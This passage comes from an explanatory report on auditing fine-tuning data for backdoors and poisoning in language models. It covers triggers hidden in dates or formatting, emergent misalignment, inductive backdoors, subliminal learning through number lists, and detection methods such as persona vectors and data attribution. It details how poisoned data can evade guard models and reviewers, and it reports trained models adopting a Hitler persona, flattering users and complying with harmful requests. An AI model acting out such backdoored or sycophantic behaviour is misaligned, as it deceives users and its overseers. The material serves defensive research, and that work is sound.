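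When the attacker had flipped the labels or used synonyms for the trigger, the researchers had to lower the threshold and test more candidates. They also used small models and a task with only two answers, which makes the comparison much easier than it would be for chat data. But another of their findings supports looking at the ends of prompts, because the attack worked on 99% of test reviews when the trigger was at the end of the review, compared with 64% when its position varied at random.

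### When clean records are the ones that cluster

An attacker can break the assumption that poisoned records look alike by varying them. Using different triggers makes counting prompt endings less effective but doesn't affect the second stage of RFTC, which uses only the responses. Varying the responses weakens RFTC, but a fixed trigger is still just as easy to count.

Varied responses are common in content-based backdoors, but the tests of RFTC and GraCeFul added the same malicious sentence, or one of a few, to otherwise normal responses. A backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests may use a different answer for every request, as in the BeaverTails data that Hughes and colleagues used. Such answers might still produce similar gradients, because they all train the model to comply, but the published tests of GraCeFul don't cover this case.

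RFTC could even delete the refusals here and keep the unsafe answers. A safe reference model would refuse the harmful requests, so the unsafe answers would probably all enter the suspicious set. But they could form the loosest cluster, which RFTC keeps. If the matched refusals were copies of one apology that the reference model words differently, they would form a compact cluster, and RFTC would delete them.

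Clean data also contains compact clusters. Suppose a shop's dataset contains 300 replies that begin "Thank you for contacting us about your return" and differ only in the order number and the date. A general reference model wouldn't write that sentence, so RFTC would probably mark the replies as suspicious and then delete them because they are so similar, even though they may be the records the shop wanted the model to learn from.

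A reviewer can usually prevent that mistake by reading a few records from each cluster. If there are 20 clusters, reading five records from each takes 100 records and shows what most of the repetition in the dataset consists of. The prompts are as informative as the responses. Every prompt in the shop's cluster concerns a return, which explains the shared reply, whereas the prompts in a poisoned cluster may have nothing in common except the trigger. The reviewer can also run a guard model or a model judge on each cluster, and one confirmed unsafe response is a reason to read all the other records in its cluster.

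### Triggers and natural features

Clusters of clean data are an example of a more general problem. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a natural feature of the data without assumptions about the data or the attack. Like any useful feature the model learns, a trigger appears in some training examples and helps the model predict the response.

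They support the argument with examples from image classification. In one, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats and kept the correct labels. A model trained on those pictures was more likely to see a cat in any image with a hat. The altered pictures were plausible, since a photographer could have put hats on real cats. Another example used a model trained on unaltered data from ImageNet, a standard photo collection. Adding a tennis ball to an unrelated image made the model more likely to answer "tennis ball". An attacker can exploit such a feature just as they would a planted one. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports similar natural backdoors in several models trained on clean data.

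These examples illustrate that every detection method depends on some assumption, and that an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. They don't formally prove that detection is impossible. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that poisoned and clean examples separate in the network's representations. Other methods assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples don't help the model with clean inputs.

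Khaddaj and colleagues prefer to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define strength by how much the model's output on examples with the feature changes when the training data includes one more such example. If *g*(*k*) is the average output after training on *k* examples with the feature, its strength is

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k).$$

This assumption follows from the attacker's aim, because the backdoor works only if the poisoned examples greatly change the model's output. The researchers proved that the examples with the strongest feature are exactly the poisoned ones if the trigger is strong enough and they can estimate each training example's effect accurately. In practice, they search for these examples approximately. In one CIFAR-10 test with 5% poison, a model trained on the data left after their deletions classified 83% of triggered images correctly,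 compared with 14% after spectral signatures. Spectral signatures did about as well in some other tests.

Each experiment required training 100,000 small models, each on a random part of the data. This is infeasible for large language models, although researchers have since looked for ways to predict what a model will learn from a dataset with less computation. The assumption can also fail when there is too much poison. In the same 5% test, random halves of the data still contained so many poisoned images that adding one more made no difference, and the measured strength of the trigger was close to zero. The trigger stood out only when the researchers used smaller samples, with 30% of the data.

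Legitimate fine-tuning data can have the same structure as a backdoor dataset. For example, a hospital might want a model to give exact drug doses when the prompt contains "clinician mode" and to recommend seeing a doctor otherwise. Its records would pair requests containing the phrase with detailed answers, and similar requests without it with refusals. An auditor could reject responses that explained how to make a bomb on the basis of a written safety policy alone, but for the drug doses, the auditor has to ask the hospital whether it requested that behaviour.

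## Backdoors whose training responses look harmless

Fine-tuning makes the responses in the data more probable, but it can also change the model in other ways that the data don't determine. Suppose a record pairs the question "Who is your favourite composer?" with the response "Wagner". A model could fit that record by memorising the answer, by acquiring a general taste for German opera, or by taking on the character of a particular person who loved Wagner. All three changes make "Wagner" more probable, and their effects differ only on prompts that aren't in the data. An auditor therefore can't tell from this response alone which change training will produce.

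The checks covered so far look for unsafe text in the responses or for repetition across records. Some backdoors use training responses that contain no unsafe text, and a few of these also have no repetition across records.

### Harmless answers to harmful prompts

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on data whose responses contained no harmful text. With the trigger, the models gave unsafe answers to up to about 80% of harmful requests they hadn't seen in training. Without it, the rate for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) stayed below 15%. When the training prompts were harmless too, that model gave unsafe answers to about 20% of harmful requests with the trigger.

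A classifier run only on responses would pass both datasets. One run on prompts would flag the poisoned records in the first dataset, because they contain requests that the model should refuse. But an auditor who assumes that every safe response to a harmful prompt is a refusal will approve these records. Each flagged prompt needs a second check, such as a search for refusal phrases, to confirm that the response is a refusal.

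Screening the prompts rules out the much more effective version of the attack, but it doesn't work against the second dataset. There, the auditor has to rely on structural searches for shared endings and identical answers.

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave no harmful continuation after training on the same kind of data. A clean result on one model therefore doesn't show that the file is safe for others. All the models in the study are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

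### Faults that only an expert would notice

Some responses look harmless because the reader doesn't know enough to recognize the harm. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with responses containing security holes that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. *Nature* published a later version of the study in January 2026.

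The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompts resembling the coding tasks raised the rate from 20% to 65%.

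In the trigger-dependent version of the experiment, the training data paired prompts containing the trigger with insecure code and all other prompts with secure code. The resulting models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen ordinary answers.

An auditor has a fair chance of catching this dataset. A guard model would probably miss the vulnerabilities, but a security scanner could find many of them, and the trigger's lift would then stand out just as it does with openly unsafe answers. The greater danger is that the auditor finds the records but underestimates the harm they could do. Fifty insecure snippets look like a contractor's carelessness, and an auditor would naturally expect them to produce a model that writes somewhat worse code. The actual harm, *H* in the decision between deleting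 records and quarantining the batch, may be far larger.

Training on bad advice has a similar effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) covers eight fields besides code, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with 6,000 requests in each. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these fields caused more misalignment than fine-tuning it on insecure code. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, so the records a reviewer is most likely to miss were at least as harmful as the rest. A judge has to know the subject to find them, and a policy that lists forbidden topics doesn't help.

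*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a version of this with a trigger. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice. In each run, every conversation had the same system message (text that a developer places before the conversation to set the model's behaviour). In one run the message was "Today is 2031-07-04." and in another it gave a session number. The models' average misalignment score was between 61 and 63 when the matching message was present at test time. Software often adds dates and session numbers to prompts, so a reviewer could easily mistake the trigger for metadata, and a script that extracts only the user's words would drop it. Every record contains the message, so comparing records doesn't help either, and the advice is the only visible evidence.

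### Prompts that excuse the response

Betley, Tan and colleagues also built a control dataset in which users openly asked for the same insecure code, for instance to teach a security class. Models trained on it showed no broad misalignment. The researchers suggested that a legitimate request explains the insecure code without implying that the assistant has bad intent.

Dubiński and colleagues retested this dataset with GPT-4.1. On the standard questions, misalignment was close to zero. When they wrapped the same questions in a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code showed almost no misalignment with or without the note. The effect was almost absent in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

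The classroom framing became a trigger because it appeared alongside the insecure code, although nobody had planted it as one. A judge that reads the prompt and response together, which is the right procedure for most records, would approve these examples because the user asked for flawed code and got it. A security scanner would flag all of them, and the auditor would then have to decide whether the stated purpose makes them acceptable. Given these results, the auditor has reason to test the trained model with that purpose in the prompt before deciding.

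### How often narrow data has broad effects

Emergent misalignment is real but far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, where deceptive answers rose by 23.1 percentage points. They then trained 12 open models on insecure code, each with two random seeds, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B became more misaligned with both seeds. Three other models did so with one seed.

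Misalignment also depended on how long the models were trained. They usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. They expressed each change as a share of the largest possible increase, so 0 means no change and 1 means the model always misbehaves. Averaged over all datasets and behaviours, the change ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Some of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since it also did worse on ordinary tests.

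The newer study found no clear link between model size and susceptibility, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein's older study did. The two findings are compatible, because the largest model in the newer study has 70 billion parameters and the consistent cases in the older one all had more than 200 billion.

The newer study also exposes a weakness in the usual test. Models trained on insecure code scored zero on average on the eight original questions, which would normally count as a clean result, but their discrimination score had risen by 0.18. The same file can be nearly harmless or seriously harmful depending on the model and the length of training, which an auditor cannot learn from the file.

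### Facts that are innocent one at a time

Insecure code is wrong in itself, but Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* that records can each look harmless and still introduce harmful behaviour together. The clearest public illustration comes from research on how models generalise. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as the favourite composer. None identified him on its own, and many blameless people could have given any one of the answers.

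The dataset also contained 3,000 ordinary records made from general instructions and school mathematics problems. The 90 biographical prompts all included an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag, and this formatting became the trigger. The model identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved normally unless the formatting was present, in which case it answered as Hitler would and became broadly misaligned.

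Dubiński and colleagues trained models on the same data. When asked for their name in the special format, the models answered "Hitler" 31% of the time, and they gave misaligned answers to 11% of the standard questions. The researchers found nothing unusual when they left out the format.

Pointwise screening would miss this backdoor. A guard model would pass all 3,090 records, and so would a person who read them in random order. The lift of the formatting instruction can't be calculated, because no response is unsafe and the base rate is zero. Counting shared phrases works much better, since the instruction appears in 90 prompts (2.9% of the data) and would rank near the top of any list of repeated endings.

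That search finds the group but doesn't explain it, since formatting instructions are also common in legitimate data. Reading five records is enough to clear a cluster of a shop's standard replies, but five records from this cluster might show only that somebody likes Wagner. The auditor has to read many of the answers together and consider who would give all of them. A model judge can do this if it receives the whole cluster in one prompt instead of one record at a time. There is some reason to expect the judge to notice the persona, because *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes how a model can adopt a persona even without training, if its prompt contains enough biographical facts that fit that persona.

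A reviewer could also object to the questions. An assistant has no favourite composer or childhood, so 90 first-person answers about a private life are odd no matter whom they describe. But developers who build characters for games or companion apps write such records on purpose.

Trying to neutralise suspicious records without deleting them can create another trigger. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that accounts for the strange answers, in the hope that the model won't give them when the instruction is gone. Dubiński and colleagues added "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the Hitler data. In nine of ten models, this suppressed the persona when the system prompt was empty. When the instruction was restored, those models called themselves Hitler almost every time. In some of them, "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered the persona.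 An auditor who searched for the exact words of the added instruction would not have anticipated other triggers like this one.

### Old names for birds

Another experiment in *Weird Generalization* used data that looks even more harmless. The user asks for a species of bird, and the assistant gives one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer used. After training on these names, GPT-4.1 took on a 19th-century persona on topics well beyond birds. The effect was much weaker in open models.

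Clarke and colleagues turned this into a backdoor by pairing the old names with users called Michael and current names with users called James or Alice. When the training data contained enough current names, Qwen3-8B gave 19th-century answers to about 72% of general questions from Michael and rarely did so for other users.

The 19th-century persona dataset is a hard test for an audit, even though the persona isn't an attack. "Swallow-tailed Hawk" is a reasonable answer to a request for a bird, and only someone who knows ornithology would notice that the name is obsolete. A word-frequency filter would flag the names as rare, but bird names are rare in any general reference text. The most promising check is to compare groups within the data. If an auditor sorted the answers by user name and asked a knowledgeable judge how the answers to Michael differ from the rest, the judge might notice the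 obsolete names. But the auditor would have to suspect the user name already, or run the comparison for every frequent word in the prompts.

### A trigger that is missing from the data

The records that teach a trigger normally contain it, but *Weird Generalization* describes a case where they don't. The researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film, a robot that protects people. When they told the model that the year was 1984, the year of the first film, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator.

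Betley, Cocola and colleagues call this an inductive backdoor, because the model works out both the trigger and the behaviour from a pattern it already knows. The training records show only the good character, and the model learned the link to the bad one earlier, when it was trained on text about the films.

Counting words can't reveal a trigger that occurs in no record, and a guard model has no unsafe response to flag. Clustering would group the records together, but a developer who ordered a dataset about a helpful robot would expect that. A reviewer might recognise the character and ask what else a model has learned about it. This question is worth asking of any dataset built around a persona, a historical period or a work of fiction, but the answer is a guess to test on the trained model, and it doesn't identify particular records to delete. Banerjee and Aarne wrote in June 2026 that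 they knew of no technique for detecting inductive backdoors.

### Number lists that pass on a trait

In all the cases so far, a person who knew the right fact could see some connection between the data and the behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025, with a published version in 2026), no such connection is visible. The researchers first give a model, the teacher, a trait, for example by telling it in a system prompt to love owls. The teacher then continues lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982", and a filter discards any output that isn't a plain list in the requested format. Finally, the researchers train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists.

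The student often acquires the trait. When asked for its favourite animal, it names the teacher's more often than it did before training, although the training data contained only numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that the original study found this reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, and also in Qwen2.5-7B. Later work has used similar amounts of data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes students trained on 10,000 records and tested with 50 questions.

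The trait can be harmful. A news report by Hughes (2026), *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, describes models that picked up violent tendencies from data that didn't mention violence. The trait can also depend on a trigger. Clarke and colleagues used a teacher model that always answered in German to write number lists for users called Michael, and mixed these with lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. The student trained on this mix answered 72% of questions from users called Michael in German and none from other users, though its training responses contained no German words.

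The effect is less mysterious when teacher and student start from the same parameters. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gives a short derivation. Let Δ be the change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J*(*x*) describe how a small change in parameters alters the model's output on a prompt *x*. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*(*x*)Δ. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step *d* is approximately the average of *J*(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*)Δ over the prompts, and therefore

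$$d \cdot \Delta \approx \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert J(x)\,\Delta \rVert^2\right] \ge 0.$$

Because a squared length can't be negative, the student's first step goes either partly in the direction of the teacher's change or at right angles to it. The argument holds whatever the prompts are about, so numbers work as well as sentences about owls, provided that the teacher's change has some effect on the numbers it produces. It applies only when the changes are small and the teacher and student share a starting point.

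The main limit in the original study was that the teacher and student needed a shared starting point. Data from GPT-4o, for example, had almost no effect on Qwen. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo showed that transfer also happens between different models but is much weaker. They trained many students with different settings and measured the share that named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any control student. The table gives that share and the median increase in probability among those students.

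| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

These are small models that haven't been trained as assistants, so the figures may not carry over to commercial systems. Tang and colleagues also obtained the effect in a Pythia model while training all of its parameters, which answers the objection in the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters.

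### What an auditor could see in the numbers

A guard model, a model judge and a human reader would all accept a list of numbers as harmless. A lift calculation would have no unsafe responses to count, and the only repeated phrases are the task's own wording. In the German example, every poisoned prompt contains the name Michael, but the name is so common that an auditor would notice it only if they already knew that Michael's lists came from a different source.

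A statistical comparison might do better. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then built artificial lists with the same frequencies and no other connection to the teacher. In Pythia models, these artificial lists passed on 40% to 92% of the effect. An auditor who has the original model could have it answer the same prompts and compare its number frequencies with those in the dataset. A marked difference would suggest that a model with some added trait or instruction wrote the data, but it wouldn't identify the trait or instruction.

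Checking only number frequencies would miss a lot in other models. In OLMo, the artificial lists retained only 5% to 36% of the effect, so most of the signal did not come from the frequencies. In models trained as assistants, shuffling the numbers within each response destroys the signal even though it leaves the frequencies unchanged, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026).

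*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes one place where the signal may sit, the few positions where teachers with different traits would write different next tokens. When researchers excluded those positions from training, most of the transfer disappeared. Finding them requires knowing what teachers with other traits would have written, but an auditor with a finished file usually has no access to the teacher.

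Deleting every mention of the trait does not stop student models from learning it. Madl trained students on a teacher's probabilities for each token, which carry more information than written text, and left the name of a favoured company out of the training. The students' probability of producing such a name still rose to an average of 0.40, about 2,500 times its earlier level, because related words carried the preference. When the trait was a tendency to agree with the user, four audits failed to detect it. Madl found no validated way to detect, before training, any of the naturally occurring forms of transfer he tested.

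A developer could decline to buy number lists, which are unusual training data for a chatbot, but it can't as easily decline ordinary instruction data. Draganov and colleagues tested eleven data-level defences against one subtle form of poisoning, and none reliably stopped it. For synthetic data, the developer can ask the supplier which model wrote the responses and under what system prompt, and can avoid data from a close relative of the model it plans to train. Asking helps only if the supplier answers honestly, and avoiding related models reduces the risk less for prose than for number lists, because prose can carry preferences between unrelated models.

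## Estimating what a dataset will teach a model

A list of numbers looks harmless to a reader, whatever effect training on it would have on a model. An auditor can estimate how training on a record would change the model instead of judging the record by its content. Several methods do this by running the records through the model and examining its internal values. Like GraCeFul, they need access to the model's parameters.

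### Projecting records onto a trait

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) treat a character trait, such as malice or flattery, as a direction in a model's activations, the numbers that a layer of the network computes as it processes text. They find this direction by prompting the model to show the trait and then to suppress it (*Where is the Mind?*, 2026). The difference between the two sets of activations gives a list of numbers *v*, the persona vector.

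The auditor then takes a record with prompt *x* and response *y*, and has the model write its own response *y*′ to the same prompt. If *a*(*x*, *y*) stands for the activation when the model processes *y* after *x*, then the record's score, in the form given by Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, is

$$\text{score}(x,y) = v \cdot \left[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\right].$$

A positive score means the training response shows more of the trait than the model's current answer, so training on it should push the model towards the trait. The average score over a dataset is a forecast of the overall shift.

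Suppose activations consist of only two numbers and *v*, the direction for malice, is (0.8, 0.6). A record's response has the activation (5, 5), which projects to 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. The model's own response has the activation (2, 4), which projects to 4, so the score is 7 − 4 = 3. Another record asks for a villain's speech in a play. Its response also projects to 7, but the speech the model would write itself projects to 6.5, so the score is only 0.5. Training on that speech would teach the model very little, because it already writes villains that way.

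Kowal and colleagues showed how this score relates to influence functions, an older statistical tool. An influence function estimates how a behaviour *φ* would change if one training record *z* counted slightly more:

$$I(z) = -\nabla_\theta \phi^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

Here ∇ denotes a gradient with respect to the model's parameters *θ*, *L*(*z*) is the loss on the record, and *H* describes how the loss over the whole training set curves as the parameters change. Kowal and colleagues replaced *φ* with the activation along a persona vector and called the result Concept Influence. If we then ignore *H* and the way two prompts share parameters, the result is roughly proportional to the projection score. The projection score is therefore a crude influence function that is fast to compute because it ignores the rest of the dataset.

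The projection score was about eight times as fast as Concept Influence, taking 142 seconds on 1,000 records compared with 1,170 seconds, not counting the work of preparing *H*. At those speeds, a dataset of 100,000 records would take about 4 hours with the projection score and about 33 hours with Concept Influence. A simpler version that skips the model's own response and uses only *v* · *a*(*x*, *y*) took 57 seconds per 1,000 records, but it would give the villain's speech the same score as the malicious record.

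To test these methods, Kowal and colleagues built four datasets in which half of the records were bad: misaligned opinions, poor medical advice, insecure code, and school mathematics with mistakes. They ranked the records, removed the highest-scoring ones, and fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on the rest. Removal substantially lowered the models' scores for malice and sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user). Training on only the highest-scoring 10–20% of records sometimes produced a more malicious model than training on the full mixture. With insecure code, the malice score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full mixture and roughly ten times as high after training on a selected part of it.

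The projection methods did well when the bad records resembled the behaviour being tested, as misaligned opinions resemble malice. On the mathematics mistakes, the simple version sometimes failed completely, and the full projection score became less reliable than influence functions. These failures matter because a judge can already spot misaligned opinions by reading the records, and an auditor most needs help when a record bears little resemblance to its effect.

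The researchers also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning a base model on all of the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its malice score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of records that the simple projection rated safest gave the same instruction-following score of 67, with a malice score of 0.8. An auditor could use the projection this way to choose good data from a large supply, even without suspecting an attack.

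The average score is of little use for finding a backdoor. If 50 of 10,000 records score 3 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.015, which ordinary variation would hide. The auditor has to look at the highest individual scores. With a content-based backdoor, those should belong to the unsafe responses, whether or not the prompt contains a trigger, and the auditor can use the scores instead of a guard model's labels to calculate lift. But the projection can't reveal what a trigger will come to mean. An invented word has no special meaning to the model before training, and a harmless response that follows it may score close to zero on every trait.

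The auditor must also choose which traits to measure. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses similar directions to follow a model through training, and it measures seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy. A 19th-century persona isn't among them, and few auditors would have added one before a model trained on old bird names took on such a persona. Even if the auditor thinks of a trait, the standard method can fail to measure it because a well-behaved model refuses to act it out. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports such refusals in 6 of 106 combinations of trait and model. Most of these refusals involved clinicians' failings or traits close to general harm, which an auditor would particularly want to measure.

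### Comparing gradients with known bad examples

Data attribution starts from examples of bad behaviour instead of a description of it. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, describe a method called DABUF. For each training record *z*, it calculates the gradient of the loss, which shows how the record would change the model's parameters, and compares it with the gradient for a small reference set of unsafe examples *R*:

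$$\text{influence}(z) = \eta \cos\left(\nabla L(R),\, \nabla L(z)\right).$$

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. The factor *η* is the average learning rate, which is the same for every record and so doesn't affect the ranking. To save memory, DABUF compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers. GraCeFul, the clustering method of Wu and colleagues, also compares gradients, but only between records in the dataset. Without reference examples, its choice of which group is poisoned is a guess.

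Pan and colleagues found that a model's own long harmful answers made poor reference examples, because most of the words in them are ordinary and obscure the few that matter. They therefore ran Llama Guard 3 over the training data instead. It flagged fewer than 200 of more than 40,000 records, and after people removed the false alarms, the rest became the reference set. Used this way, DABUF can extend a guard model's findings but can't replace the guard model.

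The researchers took 97 unsafe records from ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations, and hid them among 41,573 ordinary conversations and 127 safe answers to unsafe prompts. In another test, they hid about 65 unsafe records taken from XSTest-Response, a set with more explicit harms. Each filter removed the 100 records it ranked highest. The table shows how many of the removed records were unsafe, and how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave unsafe answers after training on the remaining data.

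| Filter | ToxicChat: unsafe records removed | ToxicChat: unsafe answers | XSTest: unsafe records removed | XSTest: unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93.3% | 0 | 50% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 16 | 96.7% | 19 | 25% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 33 | 90.0% | 57 | 50% |
| WildGuard | 46 | 90.0% | 59 | 15% |
| DABUF | 51 | 86.7% | 57 | 5% |

DABUF found the most unsafe records in ToxicChat, perhaps partly because its reference records came from the same dataset and would be expected to rank near the top. It still missed 46, and the retrained model was hardly safer. On XSTest-Response, WildGuard found slightly more than DABUF did.

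Llama Guard and DABUF each removed 57 unsafe records on XSTest-Response, but the retrained models behaved surprisingly differently. The model retrained after Llama Guard's filtering gave unsafe answers to half of the test prompts, compared with 5% for DABUF's. DABUF may have picked the records that did more damage, as a method based on training effects should. But there were only 20 test prompts, so the difference is between ten unsafe answers and one, and variation between training runs could account for part of it.

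DABUF can also search for problems that guard models have no category for. Pan and colleagues added 150 gender-biased examples to 10,000 short biographies labelled with occupations, and used biased model responses to 50 prompts as references. DABUF's top 100 records included 61 of the biased examples with a Llama model and 67 with a Gemma model. A general-purpose embedding model, used to compare texts by meaning, found 50. DABUF may therefore help an auditor with an unusual concern, such as a model that recommends one company's products, if the auditor can supply examples of that behaviour.

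DABUF needs examples of a trait to find it, so it can't find one that nobody has thought of. A trigger is less of an obstacle when the responses are openly unsafe, although none of the records in these tests had a trigger. If a reviewer has confirmed five poisoned records and estimates that another 45 remain, those five could serve as the reference set for a search through the rest of the data. The search might also find records from a template that the guard misses, if those records would change the model in a similar way to the five.

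Matched refusals make this search harder because they concern the same harmful topics as the poisoned records. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark of attribution methods, hid fewer than 100 unsafe records among 10,000 ordinary ones and found that accuracy fell substantially when the clean data included safe answers resembling the unsafe records. An auditor should therefore check that the top-ranked records comply with their requests before deleting any. Pan and colleagues warn that an attacker could manipulate influence scores to conceal unsafe records.

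A search based on a reference example can match the example's irrelevant details. Kowal and colleagues searched the training data for the source of a fine-tuned model's violent advice about revenge, which happened to mention identity checks and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence functions returned records about legal terms, tax relief and cookery. Concept Influence, which used the persona vector for malice, returned records about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. A persona vector is probably the better starting point for a search when an auditor can describe the trait and the model will produce responses that show it.

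### Behaviours that nobody named in advance

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) need neither a list of traits nor a set of bad examples to predict what a dataset will teach a model. They work with preference data, in which each prompt has two responses and a label marking the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the model to favour that response.

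The researchers pass both responses through the model and use a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that breaks activations down into thousands of features. Only a few features are active on any one piece of text, and many correspond to a concept that a person can recognise, such as scripture or refusal. The researchers group features that tend to occur together, and sort the preference pairs into clusters by topic. For each pair *i* they calculate *u*ᵢ, which is positive if a group of features is more active in the preferred response and negative if it is more active in the rejected one. They then compare each cluster *B* with the rest of the data:

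$$\Delta = \text{mean}_{i \in B}(u_i) - \text{mean}_{i \notin B}(u_i).$$

Suppose *u* for refusal averages +0.1 across the dataset but −0.4 among requests for crime fiction. Then Δ is −0.5, and the auditor can expect training to make the model refuse such requests less often. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, reads examples from each cluster and proposes a description, so the auditor doesn't have to interpret every group of features.

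Bhalla and colleagues tested the predictions on Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 preference pairs, by training a Llama model on it and measuring how its features changed. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in what the model learned (R² = 0.9) for broad changes in the responses, but only 58% for changes tied to a particular cluster of similar prompts. Many of these clusters made up only about 0.1% of the data, which the researchers suggest is often too little to have a noticeable effect on the model.

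One serious finding was that training on Dolci taught models to comply with harmful requests framed as fiction and made them less safe overall. Goodfire's own account of the research, *Predictive Data Debugging*, also describes a stranger example, a cluster of fan fiction requests in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The preferred responses contained the scene, and the rejected ones were refusals. After training, the model readily wrote such scenes, a behavior developers would be unlikely to test for.

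The closest thing to a backdoor in these results concerned flattery. The model learned from the data to praise users who asked grand, meaningless questions about physics, and it did so only with that kind of question. Standard tests showed about as much sycophancy after training as before. Nobody had planted the behaviour, but like a planted backdoor, it depended on a feature of the prompt and ordinary testing missed it.

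These calculations depend on the contrast between two responses, but a supervised fine-tuning record has only one. An auditor could have the original model write the other response, as in the projection score, but Bhalla and colleagues didn't test this, and Goodfire lists supervised fine-tuning among its plans. *What's In My Human Feedback?* has the same limitation. It also uses sparse autoencoders to describe preference data without hypotheses chosen in advance.

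Small clusters are also a difficulty. Fifty poisoned pairs would make up 0.02% of a dataset the size of Dolci, and the predictions had already weakened for clusters five times that size. As a check, the researchers rewrote 5% of the training data so that the responses mentioned goblins, and the trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated prompts. According to Goodfire, which is building the method into a product, the method identified the planted behaviour. That shows it can find a common trait, but the goblin behaviour had no trigger, and a backdoor needs far fewer records. An invented trigger word may also have no feature of its own, which would scatter the poisoned prompts among clusters for their ordinary topics.

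### Clean data that switches a backdoor on

What a record teaches can also depend on the other records in the dataset. Clarke and colleagues call one such effect homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger. In the cases they describe, poisoned records have little or no effect by themselves and create a backdoor only when the developer adds clean records of the same kind.

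Their main example is the subliminal backdoor that makes a model reply in German to users named Michael. Qwen3-8B learned it from 5,000 poisoned number lists only when the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, written for users with other names or no name. Other experiments showed the same pattern. All rates in this table are for inputs that contain the trigger.

| Behaviour | Poisoned records alone | With clean records |
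|---|---|---|
| German replies, Qwen3-8B | 0% | 72.0% |
| German replies, Gemma-3-4b-it | 0% | 98.7% |
| 19th-century persona, Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers, Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Image classifier reads other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The extra training steps that come with a larger dataset don't explain the German replies. Qwen3-8B gave none when it trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as on the largest mixture. Even 100,000 poisoned lists produced German replies at most 4% of the time. When the total was fixed at 30,000 lists and the poisoned share varied, the rate was 0% at the lowest and highest shares and peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned. A repeat gave 37% at the same share, so the height of the peak is uncertain.

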